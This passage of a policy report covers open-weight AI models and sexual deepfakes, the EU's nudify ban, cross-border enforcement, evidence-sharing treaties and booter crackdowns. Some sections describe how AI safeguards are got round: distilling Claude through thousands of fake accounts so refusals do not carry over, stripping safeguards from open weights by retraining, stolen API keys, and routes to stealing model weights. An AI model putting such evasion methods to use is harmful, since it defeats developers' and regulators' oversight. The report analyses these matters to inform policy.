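Sexual deepfakes are the clearest evidence of large-scale harm from open models. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of identifiable people. Most were small add-ons to open image generators, and 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022.

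Many of these models were on Civitai before it banned images of real people. In their later search, Wang and colleagues found only 935 such models. The two studies used different counting methods, but the lower number suggests that the models have become harder to find in public.

### The months between closed and open models

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best hosted ones, so they matter more to criminals than they would if the gap were years. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the leading models when it came out. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

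Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about nine weeks after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Its true lag, however, runs from the release of the first closed model that did as well, which on some tasks may have been older than Opus 4.5. Kimi still trailed at finding new flaws, so its lag there was certainly more than nine weeks. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using a broad index of abilities.

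Comparisons with models on general sale also understate how far ahead the leading developers are. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, so a criminal can't get that level of ability from a normal account or from an open model released soon afterwards. Until that ability is widely available, defenders with access can look for flaws that attackers can't find.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can shorten the lag because it takes far less time and computing power than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Claude's refusals don't automatically carry over to a model trained this way.

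Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a commercial interest in these claims. The campaigns it counted also took place after Kimi 2.5's release, so they can't explain how well that model did. Still, the methods it describes would be difficult to stop with bans. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, no more than an ordinary customer might make. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group.

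### What criminals choose when they have both

Many criminals still prefer hosted models, even though they could avoid supervision by downloading an open one. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 reports that Xanthorox, a service sold to hackers as an independent AI, actually ran on commercial models. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* adds that attackers are trying to automate the registration of accounts with leading developers. They probably wouldn't do this, or pay for stolen keys, if free models worked as well.

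Hosted models are more capable than open ones and don't require users to have expensive hardware. For an extortionist attacking dozens of companies, those advantages can outweigh the risk of losing an account. Someone making sexual images at home has less reason to use a hosted model, because open image generators are good enough, they run on a gaming computer and nobody sees the request.

This evidence overrepresents hosted models because their developers write most of the reports, and criminals who work entirely offline never appear in them. Some people in the reports use both hosted and privately run models. For example, a Chinese researcher used Claude to write air-defence targeting software and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Account controls therefore still inconvenience many serious offenders, but they will inconvenience fewer as open models improve.

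### Control before and after release

The strongest remaining control is the developer's decision whether to release the weights. Before release, a developer can test the model both with and without its safeguards, since others will remove them. It can also start with hosted access, watch how people misuse the model and release the weights later. A six-month delay slows researchers somewhat, but the developer cannot reverse a mistaken release.

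Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This did not reduce the models' general abilities. The models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about those threats, far more than it takes to undo ordinary refusals.

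Based on the formula and prices in the discussion of compute, that much retraining would cost only about $50. An attacker's main obstacle would be collecting the text and knowing what to include. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering protects more against novices than against experts. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

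Once a model has been published, the best place left to intervene is a model-sharing site. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner warned Hugging Face about models used to make sexual material involving children. Hugging Face, an American company with many legitimate customers, changed its terms of service. According to the regulator, people who upload models must now take steps to reduce the risk of such misuse. An anonymous uploader may ignore this requirement, but the site can then remove the model for breaching its terms. The change will have little effect unless Hugging Face checks uploads and responds quickly to complaints.

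Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use it as freely as an open model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. Developers can limit how many employees have access to the weights and how much data can leave a server, though RAND doubted that any company could yet keep out the most capable states. Anthropic says that the people in its report who stole keys took them from its customers and never got into its own systems.

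Governments can also control exports. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, with the stated aim, among others, of preventing misuse. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

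The exemption reflects the fact that a licence can't bring back a model already on computers around the world. For new models, the draft could give Beijing a say before publication, which matters because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. It is unknown whether Beijing would use that power against dangerous models or mainly to protect Chinese industry.

### The arguments over open release

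Open weights let researchers examine a model's inner workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version and test safety methods without the developer's permission. Hosted services seldom allow these things. The filtering experiment is an example of research that open models make possible, and others can check it because the researchers published their models.

Open models also give businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a security team can study malicious code that a hosted service might block. Lawful customers also don't risk losing access because a developer's classifier wrongly flags them.

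The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, weighed these benefits against the risks in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. It considered how much danger open models add beyond what closed models, search engines and textbooks already make possible. By that test, releasing another competent writing assistant adds almost nothing to what a fraudster can already do.

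The answer has probably changed for cyberattacks since 2024, because the hosted models in Anthropic's latest cases did much of the work of skilled hackers, and open models are only months behind. Advocates of restriction also point out that the benefits and harms fall on different people. The developer gains users and prestige, while the women whose faces appear in 35,000 models had no say in the release of the image generators those models were built on.

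A national ban would be a poor response, however. If the United States prohibited open weights, American researchers would lose domestic open models and criminals would download Chinese ones. A narrower rule would require developers to test their most capable models before publication and compare them with the best available open model. Developers would have to withhold the weights if the new model gave substantially more help with, for example, building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Even this rule would need Chinese cooperation to work for long, because a single developer could defeat it by publishing an equally capable model.

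## Enforcing national law against services run from abroad

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model can still forbid companies from using it against people within its borders. The EU imposed such a ban on nudify services on 2 December 2026. Many of these services operate from outside Europe and have few or no assets there that a court could seize, so the ban will test how much an EU law can achieve outside the EU.

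### Making law, judging and enforcing

International lawyers separate three powers: to make law for conduct abroad, to judge that conduct, and to enforce the judgment.

States have wide freedom to make laws that apply to foreigners whose actions affect people at home. The EU's AI Act is one such law, so a company in Belize that sells fake nudes to customers in Berlin breaks EU law just as a company in Munich would. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's amended text.

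A court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has some link to the country. American courts usually require more than a website that residents can open, but regular sales to residents are often enough. Someone must also deliver the legal papers to the company, which is difficult if it gives a false address. If the company receives them and does nothing, the judge can rule in its absence.

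A state's power to enforce its laws largely ends at its border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A German official would therefore have to ask a court in Belize for help to seize money from a bank account there. Courts in many countries will enforce damages that a foreign court has awarded to a private person. But they traditionally refuse to collect another state's taxes or criminal fines, and often treat regulators' fines the same way. So a victim who wins compensation and can locate the defendant's money may have a better chance of collecting abroad than a regulator seeking a fine.

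National law usually fails against offshore deployers at the enforcement stage. The law covers them and a court may have ruled against them, but they keep no assets where the country's officials can seize them.

### What the EU banned

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban, and the member governments and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July, but the ban applied only from 2 December.

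It covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. A separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

Consent must come from the person in the picture, not from the customer who uploads it. It must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover making the fake. Posting a holiday photograph on Instagram does not give this consent. According to the regulation's preamble, a service built to make such images should be able to collect consent reliably and prove that it did.

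A provider can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. The other concerns general image tools, and a provider is in breach only if both of these are true:

- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the forbidden material from the system without significant technical changes.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

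Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. An image editor that fails once despite good filters is probably legal, but probably not if users keep sharing a trick that defeats the filters and the provider does nothing. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The ban does not cover cartoons or the brightening of an existing nude photograph.

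In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the ban to also cover "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a named person's portrait or biography. They searched 200 websites for the 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on such pages. A gateway site may contain no AI system, so its owner could argue that the ban does not apply.

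The ban carries the AI Act's highest maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But most nudify operators are probably small firms, for which the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000, and a regulator might be unable to collect even that.

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems within the largest platforms and search engines. A typical nudify site runs on somebody else's model, so a national authority is responsible for it. Austria had not named its authority by 2 December, according to its Green party, Grüne (2026).

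### The first day of the ban

On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began, Indicator checked the ten most visited nudify sites and found that nine were still reachable from Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million.

The services' main concession to the law seemed to be a tick-box or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a sign-up that requires only an email address, with the first few pictures free. To check for other barriers, Indicator uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites. None refused it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six displayed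 a nude result for free.

This was a responsible way to test the sites, but it couldn't prove a breach. The person in the picture wasn't real, so a nude version was legal, and a site could claim it would have blocked a picture of a real person. That claim is hard to believe from a service that relies on a tick-box, but a regulator would need better evidence to defend a fine in court. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or letting testers use real photographs that volunteers donate.

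The ban was also only hours old at the time of the audit, too soon for any authority to have investigated a site, heard its defence and fined it. The audit therefore does not show how well enforcement works, but it does suggest that four months' notice had persuaded hardly any of the leading services to leave. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) adds that the one site to go offline was subject to Estonian law. Its owner may have had more to fear from an EU country's courts, but nobody has established why it closed. Checking the same operators in a year, including under any new names, would be a better test of enforcement.

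The Commission first questioned companies it can reach. On the day the ban began, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudify apps from spreading. The act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Indicator had just found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the nine surviving sites or their closed rival.

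### How other attempts have gone

Regulators and prosecutors elsewhere had already tried letters, lawsuits and fines.

| Case | Order or demand | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and 12 nudify sites, May 2026 | Give victims a way to have images removed | No public reply | Warnings only, as of mid-June 2026 |
| San Francisco and 16 nudify sites, from August 2024 | Close permanently | Two operators settled and agreed to close | Most sites offline; Clothoff still busy in October 2025 |
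| Australia and a British provider, from September 2025 | Stop customers from making child abuse images | Provider blocked Australians | Three popular services left one country |
| Britain and Undress.cc, 2025 | £55,000 in penalties | Site blocked British users early in the investigation | Site left one country |
| European privacy regulators and Clearview AI, from 2022 | About €96 million in penalties | Company denied that EU law applied | Unpaid |
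| Britain and 4chan, from 2025 | Answer the regulator's questions; a first fine of £20,000 | Refusal, and a lawsuit in the United States | 4chan did not give way |

The FTC's letters relied on a duty that fits nudify services poorly. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the FTC accused the sites of having no process for such requests and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But a site could add a request form and still generate nude images of people, which customers can save and post elsewhere. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the letters did not formally find a breach.

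San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the services themselves, 16 sites that had received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. He used California's unfair-competition law, which let the city act without waiting for a victim to sue. Louk (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* that most of the sites are no longer accessible. Louk works for the City Attorney, and a site that disappears may return under another name, so fewer operators may have quit than this suggests. The two settlements are firmer evidence, because those operators accepted court judgments requiring them to stay closed.

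Louk also describes how little a victim can do alone. A New Jersey teenager discovered in 2023 that a classmate had used Clothoff to make nude images of her. Witnesses refused to cooperate with the police, and prosecutors brought no charges. She sued the classmate, then in October 2025 sued the company that she believes runs Clothoff. She says the company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, its operators are in Belarus and its addresses in Argentina are fake. Louk concludes that governments should take the lead, since they can pursue the service instead of one user at a time.

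The Australian and British cases went better partly because the regulators asked for less. Biometric Update reports that the provider in the Australian case received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia across three of the world's most popular nudify services. It probably lost little by giving up those visits. It would lose far more by leaving the EU, if its share of European visitors resembles that of the sites in Indicator's audit. The provider was also based in Britain, where courts and regulators take such complaints seriously. An operator in a less cooperative country might have ignored the warning.

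The American company Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU. It also contested a £7.5 million British fine. One tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign government agencies, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025. Britain thus spent years establishing jurisdiction over Clearview before it could try to collect the fine.

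The American forum 4chan rejects British authority altogether. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked it for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of illegal content. After 4chan failed to answer, Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. The total was at most £26,000, so principle probably mattered more than money. 4chan's lawyer said it had broken no American law and would pay nothing. 4chan and Kiwi Farms had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the demands violated the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

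### Representatives, managers and money within reach

A government can require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, who receives legal papers and may be liable for the company's breaches. The Digital Services Act requires this of online services from outside the EU. The AI Act requires it for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models, but not specifically for nudify services, which cannot lawfully enter the market.

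A dispute in Brazil shows what requiring a local representative can accomplish. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office rather than obey court orders to suspend accounts. When X named no new representative, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the site. The court also took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the Brazilian accounts of X and the satellite company Starlink, which Elon Musk also controlled. X appointed a representative, paid its fines and came back online in October.

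X complied because it wanted its millions of Brazilian users back. The owner of a nudify site would be very unlikely to appoint a representative. But a missing representative is much easier to prove than a missing safeguard, so the rule requiring a representative could give a court quick grounds to block a site.

Managers of a service run from abroad risk arrest when they travel. In July 2006 American agents arrested David Carruthers, chief executive of the online bookmaker BetOnSports, as he changed planes in Texas. The company was listed in London and took bets from Americans through Costa Rica. It soon collapsed, and a judge later sentenced Carruthers to 33 months in prison. The Dutch privacy regulator has said it is considering whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. Such threats can worry managers who keep no money in the country but have family or business there. They only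 work if the authorities know who the managers are, and ISD could link only a few of the nudify sites it studied to a company, let alone a person.

A company may have money passing through a country even if it has no office there. A court can freeze revenue that a card processor is holding back, a developer's balance at an app store, or an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. It can often do this before the final judgment, which gives the owner less time to move the money. Prosecutors can also seize domain names if the registry is within their jurisdiction.

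### Blocking orders, mirror sites and VPNs

When nobody can reach the operator, a government can have internet providers block the site. Louk explains that under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to make providers withdraw their services from a site that does not comply. EU authorities may already have a similar power over nudify sites. A 2019 regulation on product safety checks, which also applies to AI systems, lets them restrict access to a website if nothing else will remove a serious risk and the owner has ignored an order to take the content down.

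Most blocks work through the domain name system. When a customer's browser looks up the banned name, the internet provider returns no address or sends the customer to a warning page. The customer can get around this with a VPN or by switching to another company's lookup service, which takes a few minutes. The service's operator can also open a mirror site, a copy of the service under a new name.

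Blocking a site's IP address is harder to evade but can also block lawful sites. Since 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked some of Cloudflare's addresses during football matches to stop illegal streams, which has also cut off unrelated businesses that share them. More than half the nudify sites on ISD's map used Cloudflare, so a court should order this kind of block only for an address that no lawful site uses.

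Evidence from online piracy suggests that the effect of a blocking order depends heavily on how many sites it covers. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British internet users in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs. When they blocked more than 50 sites in 2014, piracy fell and visits to paid legal services rose by 7–12%. Nudify customers have no legal service to switch to, so some may try harder to get round a block. Others, especially curious teenagers, may lose interest.

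The effect of a block depends on how many visitors use a VPN and how many find a mirror or a rival:

remaining visits = original visits × (v + (1 − v) × m)

Suppose an order covers all 6.3 million monthly EU visits in Indicator's audit. If 10% of those visits continued through a VPN and 40% of the rest moved to an unblocked site, about 2.9 million would remain. If the authorities added new mirrors to the order quickly enough to cut the second share to 10%, about 1.2 million would remain. These percentages are invented to illustrate why speed matters. Courts in several countries already grant "dynamic" orders against piracy, which let the applicant add a site's new addresses without another full hearing.

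When Britain's age checks for pornography began in July 2025, Proton reported that hourly sign-ups for its VPN had risen by more than 1,400%. Some people switched to other sites instead. According to Biometric Update, Ofcom now considers which sites have gained visitors since the checks began when it decides which ones to investigate. VPNs weaken the Australian and British successes, since a service that blocks a country's IP addresses will still serve anyone there who uses a VPN.

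### Duties on companies at home

Blocking a service in one country leaves it running everywhere else. A country can disrupt the service more widely by placing duties on the local companies that supply it. Shultz and colleagues point out that the strictest EU duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. They recommend requiring app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whether their customers include such sites.

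Their model is the British offence of "failure to prevent", which Parliament created for bribery in 2010. A company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A prosecutor does not need to prove that the directors knew. If a similar offence covered nudify services, a payment company would have to show that it had looked at what its merchants sold, and could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody had complained.

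In 2025, California extended liability to nudify websites and to platforms that help people create fake nude images. Duties on service providers can reach an anonymous deployer, but they work only where a local company is involved in the service. A site that takes only cryptocurrency and uses a host in an uncooperative country would lose little. The duties also need limits so that registrars do not turn away honest customers who look unusual.

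### When every government claims the same reach

Repressive governments can use all of these tools too. A local representative through whom an honest court can hold a company accountable can also give a repressive government someone to threaten. In 2021 Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open offices there. That September, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' Russian staff.

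Democracies that claim power over foreign services can't condemn other governments in principle for claiming it, but they can limit how they use it, for example by confining orders to their own territory. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide under the "right to be forgotten". Britain could similarly make 4chan unavailable in Britain without deciding what Americans may read. Such limits protect people abroad from another country's censorship, but they don't help people inside the censoring country, such as the Russians who wanted Navalny's app.

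Another limit is for companies to help a foreign government only against conduct that is also illegal in their own country. Nudify services meet this test in much of the world. Louk reports that all 50 US states have laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and at least 45 specifically cover deepfakes. An American host can therefore drop a nudify site at Europe's request without accepting European rules on speech. The case against 4chan is weaker under this test because several duties that Ofcom enforces have no American equivalent.

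A dishonest government could still call a critic's website pornographic or fraudulent to get it taken down. Companies should ask for evidence they can check, such as a test purchase or a copy of the illegal page, and refuse to act on an official's description alone.

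## Police cooperation against cybercrime and its record

Blocking a nudify site or fining its owner leaves the owner free to open another. An arrest can prevent that, but the police must first prove who ran the site. The proof is often in the records of an email company, web host or bank in another country, where the police have no power to collect it.

### One request for evidence, step by step

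Suppose a detective in Madrid is looking for someone who made fake nudes of a student and demanded money to keep them private. The only lead is an email account with an American company.

The company may delete its connection logs within weeks, so the detective starts with a preservation request. The request goes to a 24-hour contact point in the United States, since every party to the main cybercrime treaty must have one. The contact point has the company set aside a copy of the records for at least 60 days, but the company doesn't hand them over yet.

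A Spanish prosecutor then writes a formal request for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state asks another for evidence. Spain's justice ministry sends a translation to the US Justice Department. Many countries apply a dual criminality test to such requests, helping only if the conduct is a crime in both places. Blackmail would pass almost anywhere, but a request about insults to the Spanish king would probably fail in the United States, because American law protects such speech.

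To get the contents of messages, an American prosecutor must show a judge good reason to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. The judge issues a warrant, the company produces the messages, and the Justice Department sends them to Madrid. If the logs show that the blackmailer connected through a server in Panama, the detective has to start the process again with Panama.

Replies to requests for mutual legal assistance normally take six to 24 months, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014). Three requests made one after another could therefore take between 18 months and six years. The committee found that authorities abandon many requests, along with the investigations that depend on them. Its estimate comes from a questionnaire to governments, most of which kept no statistics,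 so it reflects officials' experience more than a count of cases.

Newer evidence suggests that the delays persist. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) surveyed judges and prosecutors in the EU about their work in 2024. Of the respondents, 73% named the length of the procedure as one of their three main problems with countries outside the EU, and 37% complained of partial replies.

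Police avoid the formal procedure when they can. The Cybercrime Convention Committee found that they shared information informally 10 to 50 times as often as they used the formal procedure, although courts often can't accept what they obtain informally. Police also ask companies directly. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to a sample of companies in 2024, of which 76% succeeded. But 82% of the requests went to Google and Meta, which have staff to answer them, so the success rate is weak evidence of how a small AI company with no published address would respond. Of the judges and prosecutors surveyed, 46% had trouble working out how or where to send a direct request.

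### What the treaties change

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud and give their police powers to preserve and seize data. Because the parties outlaw the same offences, dual criminality is easier to satisfy. The treaty made the Madrid detective's preservation request possible, but it did not remove the need for the slow formal request.

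Newer agreements are meant to let authorities request information abroad without going through the foreign government. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page describes direct requests to foreign companies for a subscriber's details and to registrars for a domain name registrant's details. The protocol also provides for joint investigations and faster help in emergencies.

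Agreements under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 go further by letting police in one country send orders for the contents of messages directly to companies in the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements with the United States. The US Justice Department told Congress that Britain had made 20,142 requests in about two years, compared with 63 by American authorities. The agreements cover only serious crimes, and Britain can't use its orders to target people in the United States.

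Since 18 August 2026, the EU has had its own system, which lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to a service provider's office or representative in another. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* lists deadlines of ten days for most orders and eight hours in emergencies. Governments were slow to prepare, and in March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive, according to ComplexDiscovery.

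The counts in the table come from the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), the Council of Europe, and Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

| Agreement | Main change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Common offences, quick preservation, contact points | In force; 82 parties, without China, India or Russia |
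| Second Additional Protocol | Direct requests for subscriber and domain-name details | Not in force; 4 ratifications of the 5 needed, and 48 other signatories |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Direct orders, including for message contents | In force with Britain (2022) and Australia (2024) |
| EU e-Evidence rules | Direct orders with short deadlines | In force since August 2026 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Similar powers and duties to Budapest, open to every state | Not in force; 96 signatories, 3 ratifications of the 40 needed |

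### The dispute over the UN convention

Russia proposed the UN convention as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, which many poorer countries regard as European. The UN convention could help where the need is greatest. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) notes that many countries in the Global South lack basic legal powers to preserve data or freeze criminal assets, and would have to create them under it. But the United States, where most of the data that foreign police want is held, has not signed.

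Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against extremism* reports that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups warned that governments would use the UN cybercrime treaty against dissidents, journalists and security researchers. One reason is that states can request electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government whose laws set such a sentence for criticism could ask another government for a critic's messages.

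The treaty's safeguards let states refuse a request that they believe aims to punish someone for political opinions, and the Council of Europe's cybercrime staff consider the text largely consistent with the Budapest Convention. However, the safeguards depend on each country's own law and willingness to use them, so they should work reasonably well when a repressive government asks Sweden for an exile's emails, but badly when it asks one of its own allies.

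Governments will meet in January 2027 to discuss a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, which may add more offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. The proposal could also make payment and advertising companies liable if they should have known that a customer was using them for crime. Russia's draft covers extremism, "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before any offence is added. That test is sensible for AI because the convention already covers hacking and fraud, whatever software the offender uses.

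Even the existing text may do little about sexual deepfakes. Article 16 requires states to outlaw sharing intimate images without consent, but it defines these as recordings that were private when made, so a fake may not qualify. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's Verdragenbank database, shows that Qatar, one of the three states to ratify so far, has opted out of Article 16 and of two articles on the sexual abuse of children.

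### Crackdowns on attacks for hire

Treaties help police build cases, but a successful case may not reduce crime. Some of the best measurements of this effect concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription costs about $10 to $20 a month, and many targets are people playing online games.

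Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks with decoy machines. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured computers to make it larger. The decoys pretended to be such computers and recorded whom the attackers were aiming at. The researchers then modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

expected attacks = attacks predicted from trend and season × e^β

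After an FBI operation in December 2018, attacks ran about 32% below the prediction. This figure comes from β, which measures the change after a police action and was −0.393 in this case (e^−0.393 is about 0.675).

The table adds two later waves of seizures that Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The last column multiplies the fall in attacks by its duration. For example, a 32% fall lasting ten weeks is equivalent to 3.2 weeks without attacks.

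| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in normal weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of Webstresser and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
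| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Little or none | – | About 0 |

These estimates probably overstate the effect of policing somewhat. Collier and colleagues looked for unexplained dips and matched them to events, so they could have mistaken a dip with another cause for a police success. The "other actions" in October 2018 also make it impossible to credit the Mirai sentences alone, and Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from publicised court cases. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues measured traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary fall after the FBI's operation.

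Differences between countries make it more likely that the police caused at least some of the falls in attacks. After police seized Webstresser, attacks on American targets fell significantly, while those on Russian targets did not. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who led the operation.

### Where booter customers went

Seizing the domain names of booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, often closed them only briefly. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. However, Vu and colleagues found that the new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

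Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so many customers must have found another supplier. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that two major booters survived both waves and kept operating steadily. After the 2018 operation, by contrast, a single surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

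Warnings to potential customers may have been the most cost-effective measure. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Its effect faded soon after it ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

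During the later operation, the NCA also set up fake booters. Anyone who registered received a warning, and some got a visit from the police. The agency revealed the scheme in March 2023 so that people would wonder whether the next booter was fake too. Messages on forums and Telegram showed that users felt less safe and that some operators left the trade. The agency used the fake sites alongside the seizures, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

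Closing the places where booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) advertise and take payment also compares well with seizing their domains. HackForums closed its booter section after its owner spoke to an FBI agent by phone, and the fall in attacks lasted longer than after any seizure. When vDOS lost PayPal, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues, but vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

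Like booters, nudify services sell cheap subscriptions to people with little technical skill, many of whom may not realise they are breaking the law. Search warnings would therefore be worth testing against them, perhaps in one country at a time so that researchers can compare the results. Success would be harder to measure than with booters, because researchers cannot use decoys to count the images people make.

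### Lessons from dark markets

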